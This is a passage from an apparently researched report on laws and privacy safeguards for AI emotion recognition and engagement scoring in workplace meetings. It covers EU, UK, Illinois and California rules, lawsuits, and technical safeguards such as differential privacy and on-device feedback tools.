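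More than 110 companies were among those lobbying for a two-year pause, according to *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays*, from the IAPP, a privacy professionals' association. Their complaint was fair, because the Commission had missed its own deadline of 2 February 2026 for explaining which systems were high-risk. It published its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) on 19 May, and the consultation ran until 23 June, according to Hogan Lovells' *European Commission publishes long-awaited guidelines on high-risk AI systems* (2026).

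The law firm Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force* (2026) stresses that the amendment didn't suspend the existing bans, and that the Act's transparency duties generally still apply from 2 August 2026. A company that reads customers' emotions from their faces must therefore tell them, but it doesn't have to meet the high-risk requirements until December 2027. The same delay covers an employer that counts workers' minutes off screen. Until then, the AI Act imposes few duties on a product that counts those minutes, but it already bans one that labels workers "bored". Data protection law applies to both.

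### Fines and enforcement

According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, the maximum fine for breaking the ban is €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher:

maximum fine = max(€35 million, 0.07 × turnover)

The two amounts are equal at a turnover of €500 million. For small and medium-sized companies, the Act uses the lower amount instead, so a start-up with a turnover of €10 million could pay at most €700,000. A fine of that size could still close a company that hasn't yet made a profit.

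No authority appears to have fined anyone under the ban. Authorities could not impose fines until 2 August 2025, and Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act Article 5 prohibited AI practices and compliance guide 2026* (2026) reports no public enforcement by mid-2026. It mentions investigations into workplace emotion recognition, but these are unconfirmed.

Some companies may have withdrawn products quietly, so the absence of fines doesn't prove that the ban has failed. But enforcement depends on separate national authorities, and employees may not know that software is scoring their faces. Without a court case, nobody knows how strictly judges would treat an engagement grade. Germany's regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, says in *Prohibited practices* that each case needs its own assessment.

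### Why an employee's consent is seldom free

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, has applied since 2018 and covers engagement scores whether or not they involve inferring emotions. An employer needs a lawful basis for processing personal data. Consent is one, but only if it is freely given and the person can refuse or withdraw it without suffering for it.

Employees can rarely consent freely. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, considers consent a problematic basis for most data processing at work because an employee may fear the consequences of refusing. It accepts exceptions where refusing has no adverse consequences. In its example, a film crew wants to record part of an office, and employees who don't want to appear get equivalent desks elsewhere until filming ends.

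A meeting score could in theory work the same way if employees could switch off their own scores without anyone noticing. An assistant that people can refuse only by stopping the notes for the whole call is not comparable to the offer of another desk. The call-centre worker in the Roemmich interviews described a worse case, in which everyone had to sign a consent form to keep their job.

Many employers would therefore have to rely on "legitimate interests", which requires them to show that the processing is necessary for a genuine purpose and that employees' rights don't outweigh that purpose. An engagement score would often fail the necessity test, because a manager who wants to know whether a presentation was clear can ask the people who watched it.

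### The Budapest Bank decision

Hungary's data protection authority applied these rules to emotion recognition in 2022, three years before the AI Act's ban. Budapest Bank had recorded customer-service calls, used AI to detect keywords and the speakers' emotions, and ranked the calls so that staff could phone dissatisfied customers back. The bank relied on its legitimate interests as its legal basis, and it hadn't properly told callers about the voice analysis. The authority fined the bank 250 million forints, roughly €650,000 at the time.

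According to the Future of Privacy Forum, the authority also ordered the bank to stop analyzing emotions in the recordings. It said that employees' interests had to be weighed separately because of their subordinate position. The authority didn't classify the voice data as biometric, so the decision didn't depend on whether the software could identify anyone.

The decision protected customers as well as employees. Under the AI Act, the bank's analysis of its own agents would now be illegal, but its analysis of callers would only be high-risk. The GDPR can therefore apply to uses that the newer ban doesn't cover, and a company shouldn't assume that it may read customers' faces just because the AI Act doesn't forbid it. But a data protection case requires an authority to examine one company's purposes and safeguards in detail, and much of that work is unnecessary where the ban applies.

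### The UK's case-by-case approach

The UK has no equivalent of the AI Act's ban and relies on its own version of the GDPR. In October 2022, its regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, warned organizations about emotion analysis, including systems that use gaze tracking and facial expressions. Stephen Bonner, then deputy commissioner, said the technology might never work and that the office had not yet seen a system that met data protection requirements. The office said it would investigate organizations that used the technology irresponsibly.

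A year later, the office published guidance that allows employers to monitor workers if they have a lawful basis, tell the workers and use the least intrusive means available. The office says consent is usually unsuitable because of the imbalance of power, and that employers must assess the risks before monitoring that is likely to be high-risk. It also warns that people working at home expect more privacy, which matters when a camera shows someone's bedroom.

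Evidence of accuracy could therefore help an employer in the UK, but it makes no difference under the EU ban. The UK approach leaves more room for useful tools, such as feedback for presenters based on combined results, but it also means employees depend on their employer's own assessment until somebody complains.

### Too narrow or too broad

In 2021, the European Data Protection Board and the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees the EU's own institutions, called emotion recognition "highly undesirable" and proposed a general ban with exceptions for purposes such as health and research. Wolters Kluwer notes that civil society groups also campaigned for a general ban. The case for one is strongest for people who can't easily go elsewhere, such as tenants or people claiming benefits, who may depend on the organization that reads their faces as much as employees depend on their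 employer.

Critics who think the Act goes too far have mostly objected to it as a whole. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that it overregulates and places excessive demands on high-risk systems, and that the 2026 amendment allowed more time without fixing this. This argument concerns the burden of compliance and doesn't show that employers should be free to infer their staff's emotions.

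A better argument that the ban is too broad concerns health. The European Commission says that a system for detecting burnout or depression at work remains prohibited, because general wellbeing doesn't count as a medical reason. Yet one man in the study by Corvite and colleagues wanted such a system to alert his employer. The ban denies him that choice to protect colleagues who couldn't safely refuse. He could still buy a mood-tracking watch and decide whether to tell his employer what it showed.

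## Illinois and California: written consent and a ban

The United States has no equivalent of the EU's ban and no comprehensive federal law on biometric data, so protections vary by state. Since 2008, Illinois has required companies to get written consent before collecting certain biometric data, including scans of face geometry. In September 2026, California banned employers from using AI to infer their employees' emotions, but the ban has not yet taken effect.

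### What companies must do in Illinois

The Illinois General Assembly's *Biometric Information Privacy Act* (2008) protects "biometric identifiers", which it lists as retina and iris scans, fingerprints, voiceprints, and scans of hand or face geometry, but not photographs. In *Identifiable to Whom?*, Ferrero (2025) traces the Act to the bankruptcy of Pay By Touch, a payment company that had stored thousands of shoppers' fingerprints. Legislators worried mainly about identity theft, since a person can get a new Social Security number but not a new fingerprint.

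A private company that wants to collect one of these identifiers must do three things:

1. Publish a policy on when it will destroy the data. The latest it can do so is when the original purpose has ended or three years after the person's last contact with the company, whichever comes first.
2. Tell the person in writing, before collecting anything, what it will collect, why, and how long it will keep and use it.
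3. Get a written release from the person, also before collecting anything. Since August 2024, an electronic signature has been enough.

Even with a release, the company can't sell the data or otherwise profit from it. It can share the data only if the person agrees or in a few other cases, such as when it receives a warrant. The Act doesn't apply to government agencies, to many financial institutions or to data collected from patients in health care.

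People can sue a company that breaks these rules and recover $1,000 if it was negligent or $5,000 if it acted intentionally or recklessly. If their actual losses are greater, they can recover those instead. In either case, they can also recover legal fees. The fixed amounts matter because few people could put a dollar value on a lost voiceprint. Nobody filed a lawsuit in the Act's first years, but Ferrero counts several thousand since 2018.

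The consent can be weak, however, because the Act accepts a release that an employee signs "as a condition of employment". An Illinois employer that met the Act's other requirements could therefore lawfully make staff sign a release for camera tracking to keep their jobs, as the call centre in the Roemmich interviews reportedly did. European regulators generally wouldn't regard such consent as freely given.

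### One payment instead of 1,500

Until 2024, a company could owe damages for every scan. Reginald Clay said his fingerprint had been scanned about 1,500 times so he could enter facilities of the railway company Union Pacific. At $5,000 a scan, that came to $7.5 million, according to Duane Morris' *Seventh Circuit Holds BIPA Amendment Applies Retroactively*. The 2024 amendment allows a person at most one recovery when a company repeatedly collects the same identifier by the same method. That would reduce Clay's maximum fixed damages for collection to $5,000. On 1 April 2026, a federal appeals court ruled that the limit also applies to cases already pending when it became law, according to Inside Privacy's *Seventh Circuit Holds That BIPA Amendment Applies Retroactively*.

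"One recovery per person" is a slightly loose summary of the amendment, because the limit applies separately to collecting the data, to disclosing it to each recipient, and to each different identifier. A company whose meeting assistant unlawfully took both a voiceprint and a face scan from a guest could therefore owe that guest two recoveries.

The damages a meeting assistant company could owe now depend mainly on how many people it records, and much less on how many meetings each person attends. If a company negligently collected voiceprints from 10,000 people in Illinois, it could owe them $10 million for collection, whether each had joined one call or fifty. The risk is still serious because this kind of product spreads from one user's calendar to another's.

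### Cruz v. Fireflies: a guest without an account

On 18 November 2025, Katelin Cruz joined a video meeting hosted by an Illinois organization, Western Illinois Dreamers. A participant had turned on Fireflies, an assistant that records and transcribes calls. A month later, Cruz sued the maker of Fireflies in federal court on behalf of herself and others in Illinois.

The complaint, *Cruz v. Fireflies.AI Corp* (2025), alleges that Fireflies took Cruz's voiceprint without meeting any of the three requirements. Cruz had no Fireflies account and says she never agreed to its terms or signed a release. According to the complaint, the software can notify participants that it is present, but not that it is collecting voiceprints. Cruz also alleges that the company has never published the required schedule for destroying biometric data.

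These are allegations, and Cruz infers the central one from Fireflies' marketing of "Speaker Recognition", which identifies different speakers in meetings and audio files. She argues that this requires making a template of each person's voice. Her case would be strong if Fireflies stores a template and uses it to recognize the same person in later meetings, but weaker if the software only separates speakers during one call and then discards the measurements. Workplace Privacy Report, an employment-law blog, says it "remains to be seen" whether Fireflies collects biometric data at all.

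The complaint raises a practical problem for every assistant that records guests. The host has accepted the company's terms, but a guest may never have visited its website. If the Act applies, the company needs the guest's own release, with a signature or its electronic equivalent, before it takes the voiceprint. The host's agreement does not replace that release, and neither does a chat message that explains how to opt out.

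Plaintiffs have also sued Otter, Microsoft and, in September 2026, Zoom over voiceprints. None of these cases is about engagement scores, but a ruling on voiceprints could still affect cases about face scans, because the Act lists voiceprints and face geometry in the same sentence.

### Whether a face scan has to identify someone

Courts disagree about whether the Act covers software that reads facial expressions without identifying anyone, partly because of how legislators worded two definitions. "Biometric information" must be "used to identify an individual", but the definition of "biometric identifier" lists the scans without that condition. Plaintiffs therefore argue that a scan of face geometry counts whatever the company does with it. Companies reply that a scan that can't identify anyone isn't an identifier.

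A 2008 draft from the Illinois General Assembly would have settled whether a biometric identifier must be able to identify a person. It defined the term as a characteristic "which can be used to uniquely identify an individual", but the final definition leaves those words out. Plaintiffs can argue that legislators dropped the condition on purpose, while companies can argue that listing specific identifiers, such as fingerprints and iris scans, made it unnecessary.

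Two rulings in 2024 favoured the companies. In *Zellmer v. Meta*, the federal appeals court for the western states dismissed a claim over a "face signature", a string of numbers that Meta had computed from the plaintiff's face. The court found that the numbers couldn't identify him and could at most indicate his age and gender. A few days earlier, a federal court in Illinois had dismissed a suit against X over hashes, short codes computed from photographs. Inside Class Actions' *Illinois Federal Court Dismisses BIPA Suit Against X* (2024) reports that the plaintiff hadn't alleged that the hashes could identify the people in the pictures. On this reasoning, the Act probably doesn't cover numbers that reveal only whether someone is bored.

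But the Act can apply even if a company doesn't identify anyone, at least according to a May 2025 ruling about cameras in lorry cabs. The haulage firm HMD Trucking argued that drivers had to show it used their face scans to identify them. Judge Shah disagreed and held that a scan need only be "capable of identifying an individual", according to Land Line, a trucking magazine.

Under that test, the answer could differ for each kind of data an engagement tool holds. A 20° head angle or a gaze direction doesn't identify anyone. The 468 landmarks behind the head angle are more likely to, because they describe the shape of a particular face. Even software not designed to recognize people may retain information about who they are, as Goyal and colleagues found with CLIP. A plaintiff would need an expert to show that the stored data could identify someone, and a company that deleted the landmarks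 after each frame would be harder to sue successfully.

Since *Zellmer*, some courts have narrowed the Act further by asking whether the company that collected the data could itself identify the person. Ferrero argues that the Act should apply if anyone could identify the person, because a company might otherwise escape liability by passing the scan to someone who knows the name. In most meetings, the software already has the person's name and shows it under their face. A company could still argue that the name came from the login, not the scan. The Illinois Supreme Court had not yet settled these questions when Ferrero wrote in 2025.

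### Lawsuits over emotion scores and distraction

No suit appears to have challenged a live engagement score in a video meeting. The nearest case concerns Brainshark, which analyzed practice videos recorded by salespeople. The complaint in *Wilk v. Brainshark, Inc* (2021) quotes the company as saying that its software checked every second of a video for eight emotions and reported how often each appeared, for example "95% happiness". The software also scored presentations automatically, which the complaint says helped managers train and coach their staff.

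In *Wilk v. Brainshark, Inc.* (2022), the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois refused to dismiss the case. The same court reached a similar decision about job interviews in *Deyerler v. HireVue, Inc.* (2024). Six applicants alleged that HireVue had collected their face geometry to assess them. HireVue replied that the facial scans weren't biometric identifiers, but Judge Jeremy Daniel pointed out that the Act expressly lists face geometry. HireVue also argued that a separate Illinois law on AI video interviews applied instead. The judge saw no reason a company couldn't be subject to both laws.

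In both decisions, the judge had to assume that the plaintiffs' factual claims were true and decide only whether they would amount to a violation, so neither decision found that the company broke the law. HireVue's former head of product stated that only one of the six plaintiffs had gone through an interview that used its assessment software, but the judge couldn't consider that evidence at that stage. Both decisions also came before *Zellmer*, which doesn't bind courts in Illinois but gives companies a better argument.

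Lytx makes cameras that watch lorry drivers for signs of distraction. In July 2025, a judge approved a $4.25 million settlement of claims that it had scanned drivers' faces without proper notice or consent, according to the law firm Willkie (2025). Lytx maintains that its technology detects behaviour such as texting or eating, doesn't collect facial geometry, and falls outside the Act. The settlement didn't resolve whether Lytx is right, though it shows that a company may pay a lot to avoid testing this argument.

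### California's ban on inferring employees' emotions

California's law, Assembly Bill 1883, applies whether or not the software can identify anyone. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 30 September 2026 with three other laws on AI at work, according to Xinhua's *California governor signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026). The official text, reproduced in CalMatters' *AB 1883* (2026), forbids employers to use AI surveillance tools on employees for "recognizing, or making inferences or predictions about, an individual's emotional state" or for collecting neural data, which are measurements of nervous system activity.

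The bill sets no start date, so by default it would take effect on 1 January 2027. California laws generally take effect on the following 1 January unless they specify another date, according to the law firm Wiley's *California Closes Legislative Session with Significant AI and Privacy Developments*.

California's law is broader in one respect than the EU's ban, which doesn't apply to emotions inferred from text. Its definition of a surveillance tool includes any system that collects employees' communications. In Europe, Read AI bases its Sentiment score on words alone, but a California employer would probably break the law by using that version to score its staff's mood. The law also covers public employers, including cities and the University of California.

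It is narrower in other respects. It applies to employers but not to the companies that sell the tools. It defines an employee only as "a person employed by an employer", which probably leaves out job applicants and guests from other companies. Earlier versions of the bill covered independent contractors, but legislators removed them.

The law also does not define "emotional state". The term clearly covers happiness and anger, and probably boredom. Attention is more doubtful, because a company could argue that a low attention score describes where people look or what they are thinking about, not how they feel. *Workplace surveillance tools* (2026), an April analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, suggests that attention scoring was among the practices that worried legislators. It mentions webcams that record eye movements and facial expressions to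 judge whether employees are "appropriately attentive". But legislators chose to ban inferences about emotions, so a simple count of minutes spent looking away from the screen would probably remain legal.

Another change in wording may matter for meeting assistants. An earlier version banned any AI surveillance tool "capable of" recognizing emotions, which would have covered an assistant even with its mood scores switched off. The final law bans using the tool to recognize emotions. An employer that leaves the scores on but wants only the notes might claim it isn't using the assistant for that. Switching the scores off would be safer.

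### Safety and federal work

The law doesn't prohibit using a surveillance tool "to ensure safety". An earlier version had allowed this only if the tool made no inferences from workers' emotions, but legislators deleted that condition. An employer can therefore argue that it may monitor a crane operator for panic, although a court might read the provision more narrowly. The law has no separate exception for medical uses, so a tool that looks for depression among office staff would need to qualify as a safety measure.

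A second exception covers work on aircraft for national airspace and on products or services for defence, national security or space. It applies only where the employer reasonably needs the tool to comply with a federal law, regulation or contract, so a defence contractor couldn't use it to justify scoring mood in its sales meetings.

### A penalty of up to $500

The "$500 penalty" reported in news of the law is the maximum for each violation. A court case can also lead to punitive damages, legal fees and an order to stop.

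The law doesn't specify how to count violations. Suppose an employer scores the mood of 100 employees in 50 meetings each. The maximum penalty is $500 if using the tool is one violation, $50,000 if each employee counts as one, and $2.5 million if each score does. Illinois had the same problem with repeated fingerprint scans and didn't change its law until 2024.

The Labor Commissioner, who enforces the state's employment laws, or a public prosecutor can bring a case. Earlier versions of the bill also let workers sue, but according to the California Hospital Association's *Bill Tracker*, amendments in the Senate Appropriations Committee removed that right. The California Farm Bureau's *Legislature Passes Workplace Technology Restraints, Tech Displacement Notice Bills* (2026) was therefore wrong to say in September that employees could sue. One clause still lists employees among those who "may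 recover a penalty", so a lawyer may still try to sue on their behalf. Otherwise, workers who suspect that software is scoring their faces must persuade an official to investigate.

### What unions and employers argued

The California Federation of Labor Unions, which sponsored the bill, told the Assembly committee that call-centre software had monitored whether agents sounded happy and sent reports to supervisors. It argued that such tools may misread people from other cultures, and that employers could use monitoring to find and discourage workers who might unionize. Oakland Privacy, which had also signed the 2022 letter to Zoom, wrote that how people feel on a given day is "literally what privacy is made of", an objection that would apply even if the software were more accurate.

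Business groups, including TechNet and the California Grocers Association, wanted to keep tools that detect shouting or calls for help, spot unsafe driving, or flag inappropriate behaviour towards customers. They also objected to a clause on protected activities such as strikes, because a security camera can't turn itself off when a strike begins. Cities and counties feared that judges might apply the bill to ordinary software such as Teams or Slack.

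Many of these objections were reasonable responses to the version before the committee, which also restricted facial recognition, gait analysis, and inferences about protected activities. Legislators later removed all three restrictions. The law that Newsom signed doesn't stop an employer from installing a camera, using Slack, or running software that flags an agent's abusive words, as long as the software doesn't also infer that the agent is angry. The Farm Bureau's complaint that the bill severely restrained productivity monitoring fits the earlier versions much better than the final law.

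### Why a narrow ban passed where notices failed

California's legislators first tried to make employers disclose their monitoring. LegiPlex's *AB 1221* describes a 2025 bill that would have required employers to give workers 30 days' written notice before introducing a surveillance tool. Business groups later called the bill the predecessor of AB 1883. Another bill, SB 238, would have required employers to report all their surveillance tools to the state every year and the state to publish the reports, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Workplace surveillance tools* (2025). It passed the Senate 27 to 10 in June 2025, but LegiScan's *CA SB238* (2025) lists it as pending in an Assembly committee.

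California's SB 7, the "No Robo Bosses Act", would have prevented employers from relying solely on automated systems to discipline or fire people, and from using them to infer characteristics such as religion. Governor Newsom vetoed it in October 2025 as overly broad, according to Bloomberg Government's *California Governor Vetoes Bill on AI Use in Worker Discipline* (2025). Brightmine's *California Passes a Bunch of New Employment Laws* reports that he objected to "unfocused notification requirements" that would have applied even to harmless tools.

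The ban in AB 1883 was easier to pass than a duty to tell people because a notice rule creates paperwork for every employer with a key card or a security camera, while the ban affects only employers that try to read emotions. It therefore leaves most workplace monitoring untouched.

Newsom signed SB 947, a successor to SB 7, on the same day as AB 1883. From July 2027, it will bar employers from disciplining or dismissing workers based solely on an automated system. If an employer relies mainly on such a system, a person must check the decision against other relevant information. This could help a note-taker whom software has repeatedly marked as inattentive, even if attention isn't an emotional state. In *California just passed the strongest AI labor laws in the US*, Merchant (2026) quotes Annette Bernhardt of the UC Berkeley Labor Center, who calls the new laws a breakthrough but says much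 more is needed.

### Permission or prohibition

The two states' laws would treat the same software quite differently.

| Use | Illinois | California, once the ban applies |
|---|---|---|
| An employer infers its staff's mood from their faces | Legal with a written release, which may not be necessary if the scan can't identify anyone | Banned, apart from the exceptions |
| An employer infers its staff's mood from a transcript | Outside the Act | Banned, apart from the exceptions |
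| A company scores a job applicant's face | Same as for staff | Probably outside the ban |
| A headset maker collects an iris scan from a customer | Legal with a written release | Outside the ban |

An Illinois release best protects people who can easily refuse to sign it. A customer who doesn't like a headset's terms can return it, and someone in Cruz's position could leave a call if the assistant asked for a signature first. The release gives much less protection to an employee whose job depends on signing.

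Under California's ban, that employee doesn't need the courage to explain to a manager why they would rather not be scored, but the ban also overrides people who would happily agree. A salesperson in Chicago who wants the employer's software to coach them on how cheerful they look can sign the consent form and use it. A colleague in Los Angeles would have to buy a similar tool privately, because the ban has no exception for consent.

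## Proposed safeguards: local processing, added noise, private feedback and consent rules

Researchers have proposed four safeguards for camera-based measurement, which protect people at different points: analyzing the images on the user's own machine, adding random noise to published figures, limiting coaching tools to reporting only to their owners, and setting rules about consent.

| Safeguard | Capture | Inference | Use |
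|---|---|---|---|
| Local processing | Keeps pictures off other people's computers | No protection | No protection once a score leaves the machine |
| Added noise | No protection | Limits what a published figure reveals about one person | Makes individual scores useless to a manager |
| Private feedback | Depends on where the analysis happens | No protection | Keeps the result from everyone else |
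| Consent rules | Can prevent it | Can prevent it | Can limit who sees the result, and for how long |

### Analyzing pictures on the user's own machine

An hour of video at 30 frames a second is 108,000 pictures, often showing the user's bedroom as well as their face. With local processing, the user's computer analyzes the pictures and sends out only the result, or nothing. If it deletes each picture straight away, hackers can't steal the footage from a company's server, and the company can't return to it years later to measure the user's pulse or train a new product.

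Ordinary laptops can already analyze faces locally. *FaceValue* (Park, Tang and Chevalier, 2026) describes a tool of the same name that interprets its user's expressions and head movements. The tool processes more than 10 frames a second on a MacBook's M1 chip and keeps no log. *Exploring a Real-time Feedback Display of Non-verbal Cues in Online Work Meetings* (Chow, Rutishauser and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar tool, Novecs, which detects smiles, nods, posture and gaze, and normally deletes each picture after analyzing it.

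But local processing does not protect people when the score itself leaves the machine, as in the Vonage demonstration. An employee whose laptop reports an attention score of 58 to a manager could lose a promotion over it, even if the pictures never leave the laptop. Deleting the pictures can also make a wrong score harder to contest. An employee wrongly scored as inattentive while taking notes, for example, would have no video to prove it.

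It also matters who controls the computer. Novecs stores the cues it detects in a database on the user's machine. That record is private on a personal laptop, but many employers can read files on the laptops they issue. FaceValue avoids this by storing nothing, though three of its 13 users mentioned the risk that organizers might get the data or that others might see the display by accident. A company that advertises local processing should also disclose what leaves the machine, because a manager may want only a single number computed from those 108,000 pictures.

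### Why an average can expose one person

A company could publish averages instead of individual scores. *Hypothetical Risks Should Not Get in the Way of the Rollout* (2022), from the American technology policy think tank ITIF, argues that headset platforms may prefer aggregated and anonymized figures, such as average gaze time, which "would avoid most privacy concerns". This is a good argument for platforms with millions of users, but a much weaker one for a team of ten.

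Suppose a report shows that ten people spent an average of 82% of a meeting looking at the screen, and a second version that leaves out one colleague gives an average of 90%. Anyone who sees both can work out that colleague's share:

10 × 82 − 9 × 90 = 10%

Differential privacy limits this kind of leak. Take two sets of data, D and D′, that are identical except for one person's data. A method M of publishing results is ε-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible results,

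Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S]

One person's data can therefore change the probability of any result by a factor of at most e^ε. The number ε (epsilon) is called the privacy budget, and a smaller budget means stronger protection. At ε = 1, the factor is about 2.7. The limit holds even if an attacker already knows everyone else's data.

Elfares, Reisert and colleagues (2025), in *Gaze3P*, express the same limit as an attacker's chance of guessing correctly. Suppose the attacker thinks D and D′ equally likely and then sees the published result. The chance of picking the right one is at most

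e^ε / (1 + e^ε)

At ε = 0.1 this is 52%, barely better than a coin toss. It is 73% at ε = 1 and over 99% at ε = 5.

### Useful for 200 people, useless for ten

The usual way to meet the limit is to add a random number, positive or negative, to the result before publishing it. The size of that noise depends on how far one person could move the result. Someone's share of time looking at the screen can be anything from 0 to 100%, so in a meeting of *n* people, one person can move the average by at most 100/*n* percentage points. If the noise comes from a Laplace distribution, a symmetrical curve with a sharp peak at zero, its average size in percentage points is

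100 / (*n* × ε)

The table uses ε = 1. In the last column, that budget has to cover 20 meetings of the same people.

| People measured | Average noise | Noise exceeded in one result in 20 | Average noise per meeting, over 20 meetings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 points | 30 points | 200 points |
| 50 | 2 points | 6 points | 40 points |
| 200 | 0.5 points | 1.5 points | 10 points |

In a small meeting, noise strong enough to protect people makes the average too inaccurate to be useful to a presenter. With ten people, a true average of 80% could easily come out as 70% or 90%. Raising ε to 5 would reduce the noise to 2 points, but an attacker could then guess correctly up to 99% of the time. With 200 people, the noise is probably smaller than the webcam's own errors.

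Regular meetings make this harder because privacy budgets add up. A team that publishes a figure with ε = 1 every week has used a total of 20 after 20 weeks. To keep the total at 1, the team must limit each meeting to a budget of 0.05, which makes the noise 20 times as large.

Someone also has to hold the true readings before adding the noise. If participants trust nobody with them, each laptop can add noise to its own reading before sending it. For a single person, *n* is 1, so at ε = 1 the noise averages 100 points on a 100-point scale. An average of 200 such readings would typically be off by about 8 points, which might still distinguish a lively lecture from a dull one, but an average of ten would be off by about 35. Noise therefore can't make individual engagement scores both private and useful, because a score that reveals almost nothing about an employee can't be used to judge that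 employee.

In large audiences, people turn their cameras off. Murali, Hernandez and colleagues surveyed 175 employees of a large technology company for *AffectiveSpotlight* (2021). About 85% would consider sharing their video with an audience of fewer than five, but only 45% with more than 50. If 90 people out of 200 have their cameras on, the noise is still only about one point, but the average covers only those who chose to be visible, and they may well be paying more attention than the rest.

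### Hiding the reader but not the reading

Noise can also protect detailed eye-tracking data. *Privacy-Aware Eye Tracking Using Differential Privacy* (Steil, Hagestedt and colleagues, 2019) tested whether noise could hide who was reading without hiding what they read. Twenty people wore a virtual-reality headset with an eye tracker and read a comic, an online newspaper and a textbook for about ten minutes each.

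The researchers summarized the eye movements as 52 numbers, such as how long the eyes rested on one spot and how wide the pupils were, and added noise to those numbers. They didn't add noise to the raw eye movements because an attacker could easily remove it by smoothing the data. A reading assistant could use the numbers to recognize the type of document, which a random guess would get right a third of the time. An attacker would want to learn the reader's gender or identity from them.

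With ε = 15, software trained on noisy data guessed gender little better than chance but recognized the type of document about 55% of the time. Software trained on clean data performed better on the noisy data. At ε = 20, it recognized the type of document about 70% of the time and guessed gender less accurately than chance.

To test identification, the researchers gave the attacker clean samples from all 20 readers. At ε = 40, the attacker identified the reader in half of the noisy samples. At ε = 15, this fell to 6.4%, compared with 5% for random guessing. Software could still recognize the document about 70% of the time at that noise level.

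The noise defeated these attacks, but the formal guarantee is very weak. At ε = 15, one person's data could make a result up to 3.3 million times as likely (e¹⁵), and the guarantee caps an attacker's accuracy at practically 100%. Steil and colleagues leave it unclear whether ε = 15 applies to each of the 52 numbers or to all of them together. If it applies to each, the total is 52 × 15 = 780. The evidence that the noise protects people is therefore that one kind of classifier failed on data from 20 people, and a more capable attacker might succeed.

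### Choosing the noise by watching the eyes

People differ in what they want to keep private, so one value of ε may protect some of them too little and others more than they need. Questionnaires don't fully solve this, because people often don't act on the preferences they report. Elfares and colleagues propose estimating those preferences from gaze. They recorded 100 people looking at 1,000 images, some of which showed private things such as credit cards or medical histories. Participants rated the images from 1 (very private) to 7 (very safe). The researchers trained software to predict these ratings from gaze alone, reported high accuracy, and used the predictions to set ε.

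This could make the noise less wasteful, but the system would have to infer what someone thinks from their eyes in order to protect them from such inferences. A sudden increase in noise could also suggest that the person was looking at something private. The study used a laboratory tracker that took 2,000 readings a second while participants kept their heads on a chin rest, so it is quite unclear whether the method would work in a meeting.

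A researcher interviewed in Ulm University's *Data Data Data* doubts that manufacturers will soon build such protections into consumer devices. Many of these protections add noise or delay, and many applications need very precise eye tracking.

### Showing a presenter the most expressive faces

AffectiveSpotlight, a Microsoft Teams bot built by a group mostly from Microsoft Research, analyzes listeners' expressions and head movements to give a presenter feedback. It gives most weight to nods and to furrowed brows, which it treats as a sign of confusion. Every 15 seconds, it picks the listener who has reacted most and shows the presenter that person's live video. The software scores each listener, but the presenter sees only the face, without a score or label, and has to interpret it as they would in a lecture hall.

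Murali and colleagues tested AffectiveSpotlight with 117 people in 14 groups. One person in each group gave three short talks, one with AffectiveSpotlight, one with a version that picked listeners at random, and one with the ordinary Teams display. Presenters rated how easily they could see the audience's non-verbal feedback at 5.9 out of 7 with AffectiveSpotlight, 4.7 with the random version and 5.0 with ordinary Teams. Their opinions of how engaging their talks had been were also closer to the audience's with AffectiveSpotlight.

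They also talked longer, averaging 264 seconds compared with 202 and 207. Murali and colleagues suggest that presenters who could see reactions were less inclined to withdraw. But listeners didn't rate these talks as significantly better or more engaging, so it was mainly the presenters who benefited.

Some participants were uneasy about whose faces appeared. AffectiveSpotlight showed 40% of the listeners, while the random version showed 87%. One presenter worried that AffectiveSpotlight could favour certain faces and personality types. One listener found it off-putting that a presenter kept joking because one or two people were amused. A few participants said they would rather not contribute because they might be multitasking or found video analysis invasive. Several wanted the analysis to run on their own computers.

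The researchers hadn't told listeners how the system worked, because they wanted consistent reactions. The study therefore can't show whether people would start nodding for the camera if they knew. For real use, Murali and colleagues recommend requiring the presenter to start the system and the audience to accept it. They also want listeners to know when the presenter is receiving information and what that information is.

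### Showing people their own cues

FaceValue and Novecs give feedback to the person on camera. FaceValue surrounds the user's picture of themselves with colours and comic-book symbols, such as a green outline for a smile or a popping vein for an apparently angry face. Novecs has a plainer display that shows the minutes since the user's last smile or nod and changes colour when their posture or gaze departs from a target they chose. Both research teams tested their tools in participants' own meetings.

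| | Novecs (2025) | FaceValue (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 18 people in Switzerland and Canada, mostly professionals | 13 people in Canada, mostly students and researchers |
| Meetings | 106 without feedback, then 173 with it | 65 with feedback |
| Main reported benefit | 13 became more aware of their non-verbal cues | 10 paid more attention to what their face might convey |
| Interest in using it | 15 of the 17 who gave a clear answer would consider it | 11 preferred it to seeing their ordinary picture or none |

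The tools made many mistakes. When Novecs users checked its readings on a sample of pictures of themselves, the readings were right 74% of the time overall and 67% of the time for gaze, compared with about half the time for guessing. The sample deliberately included difficult cases. FaceValue tended to mark one user as negative when they were thinking, and its readings seemed random to another.

Such mistakes do much less harm in a private tool. A user who knows they were thinking can ignore the popping vein, but a manager who saw it might not. One FaceValue user said the false readings disappeared too quickly to really matter.

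The evidence that the tools improve communication is weak. Neither study surveyed the other people in the meetings. Novecs users rated their satisfaction with their own cues at 3.43 out of 5 with the feedback and 3.46 without it. One FaceValue user credited the tool after an interviewer called them "lovely and brilliant", but interviewers also praise people who don't use it. Meta's research division helped to fund FaceValue, though Park and colleagues openly acknowledge relying on users' own reports.

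Nobody who used Novecs raised a privacy concern. Chow and colleagues point out that they didn't ask about privacy directly and that people who dislike such tools may not have volunteered. Ten FaceValue users reported no privacy problem with private feedback, and one said they might have second thoughts if the other person could see the display.

Users complained more about the effort. Four FaceValue users mentioned fatigue or extra mental effort, and one Novecs user feared that constant reminders would lead to burnout. That user admitted to smiling or nodding just to keep the timer down. Another found Novecs useful for remembering to smile at a supervisor's requests: "I pretend to be happy." Call-centre workers described the same emotional labour, but these users were supervising themselves.

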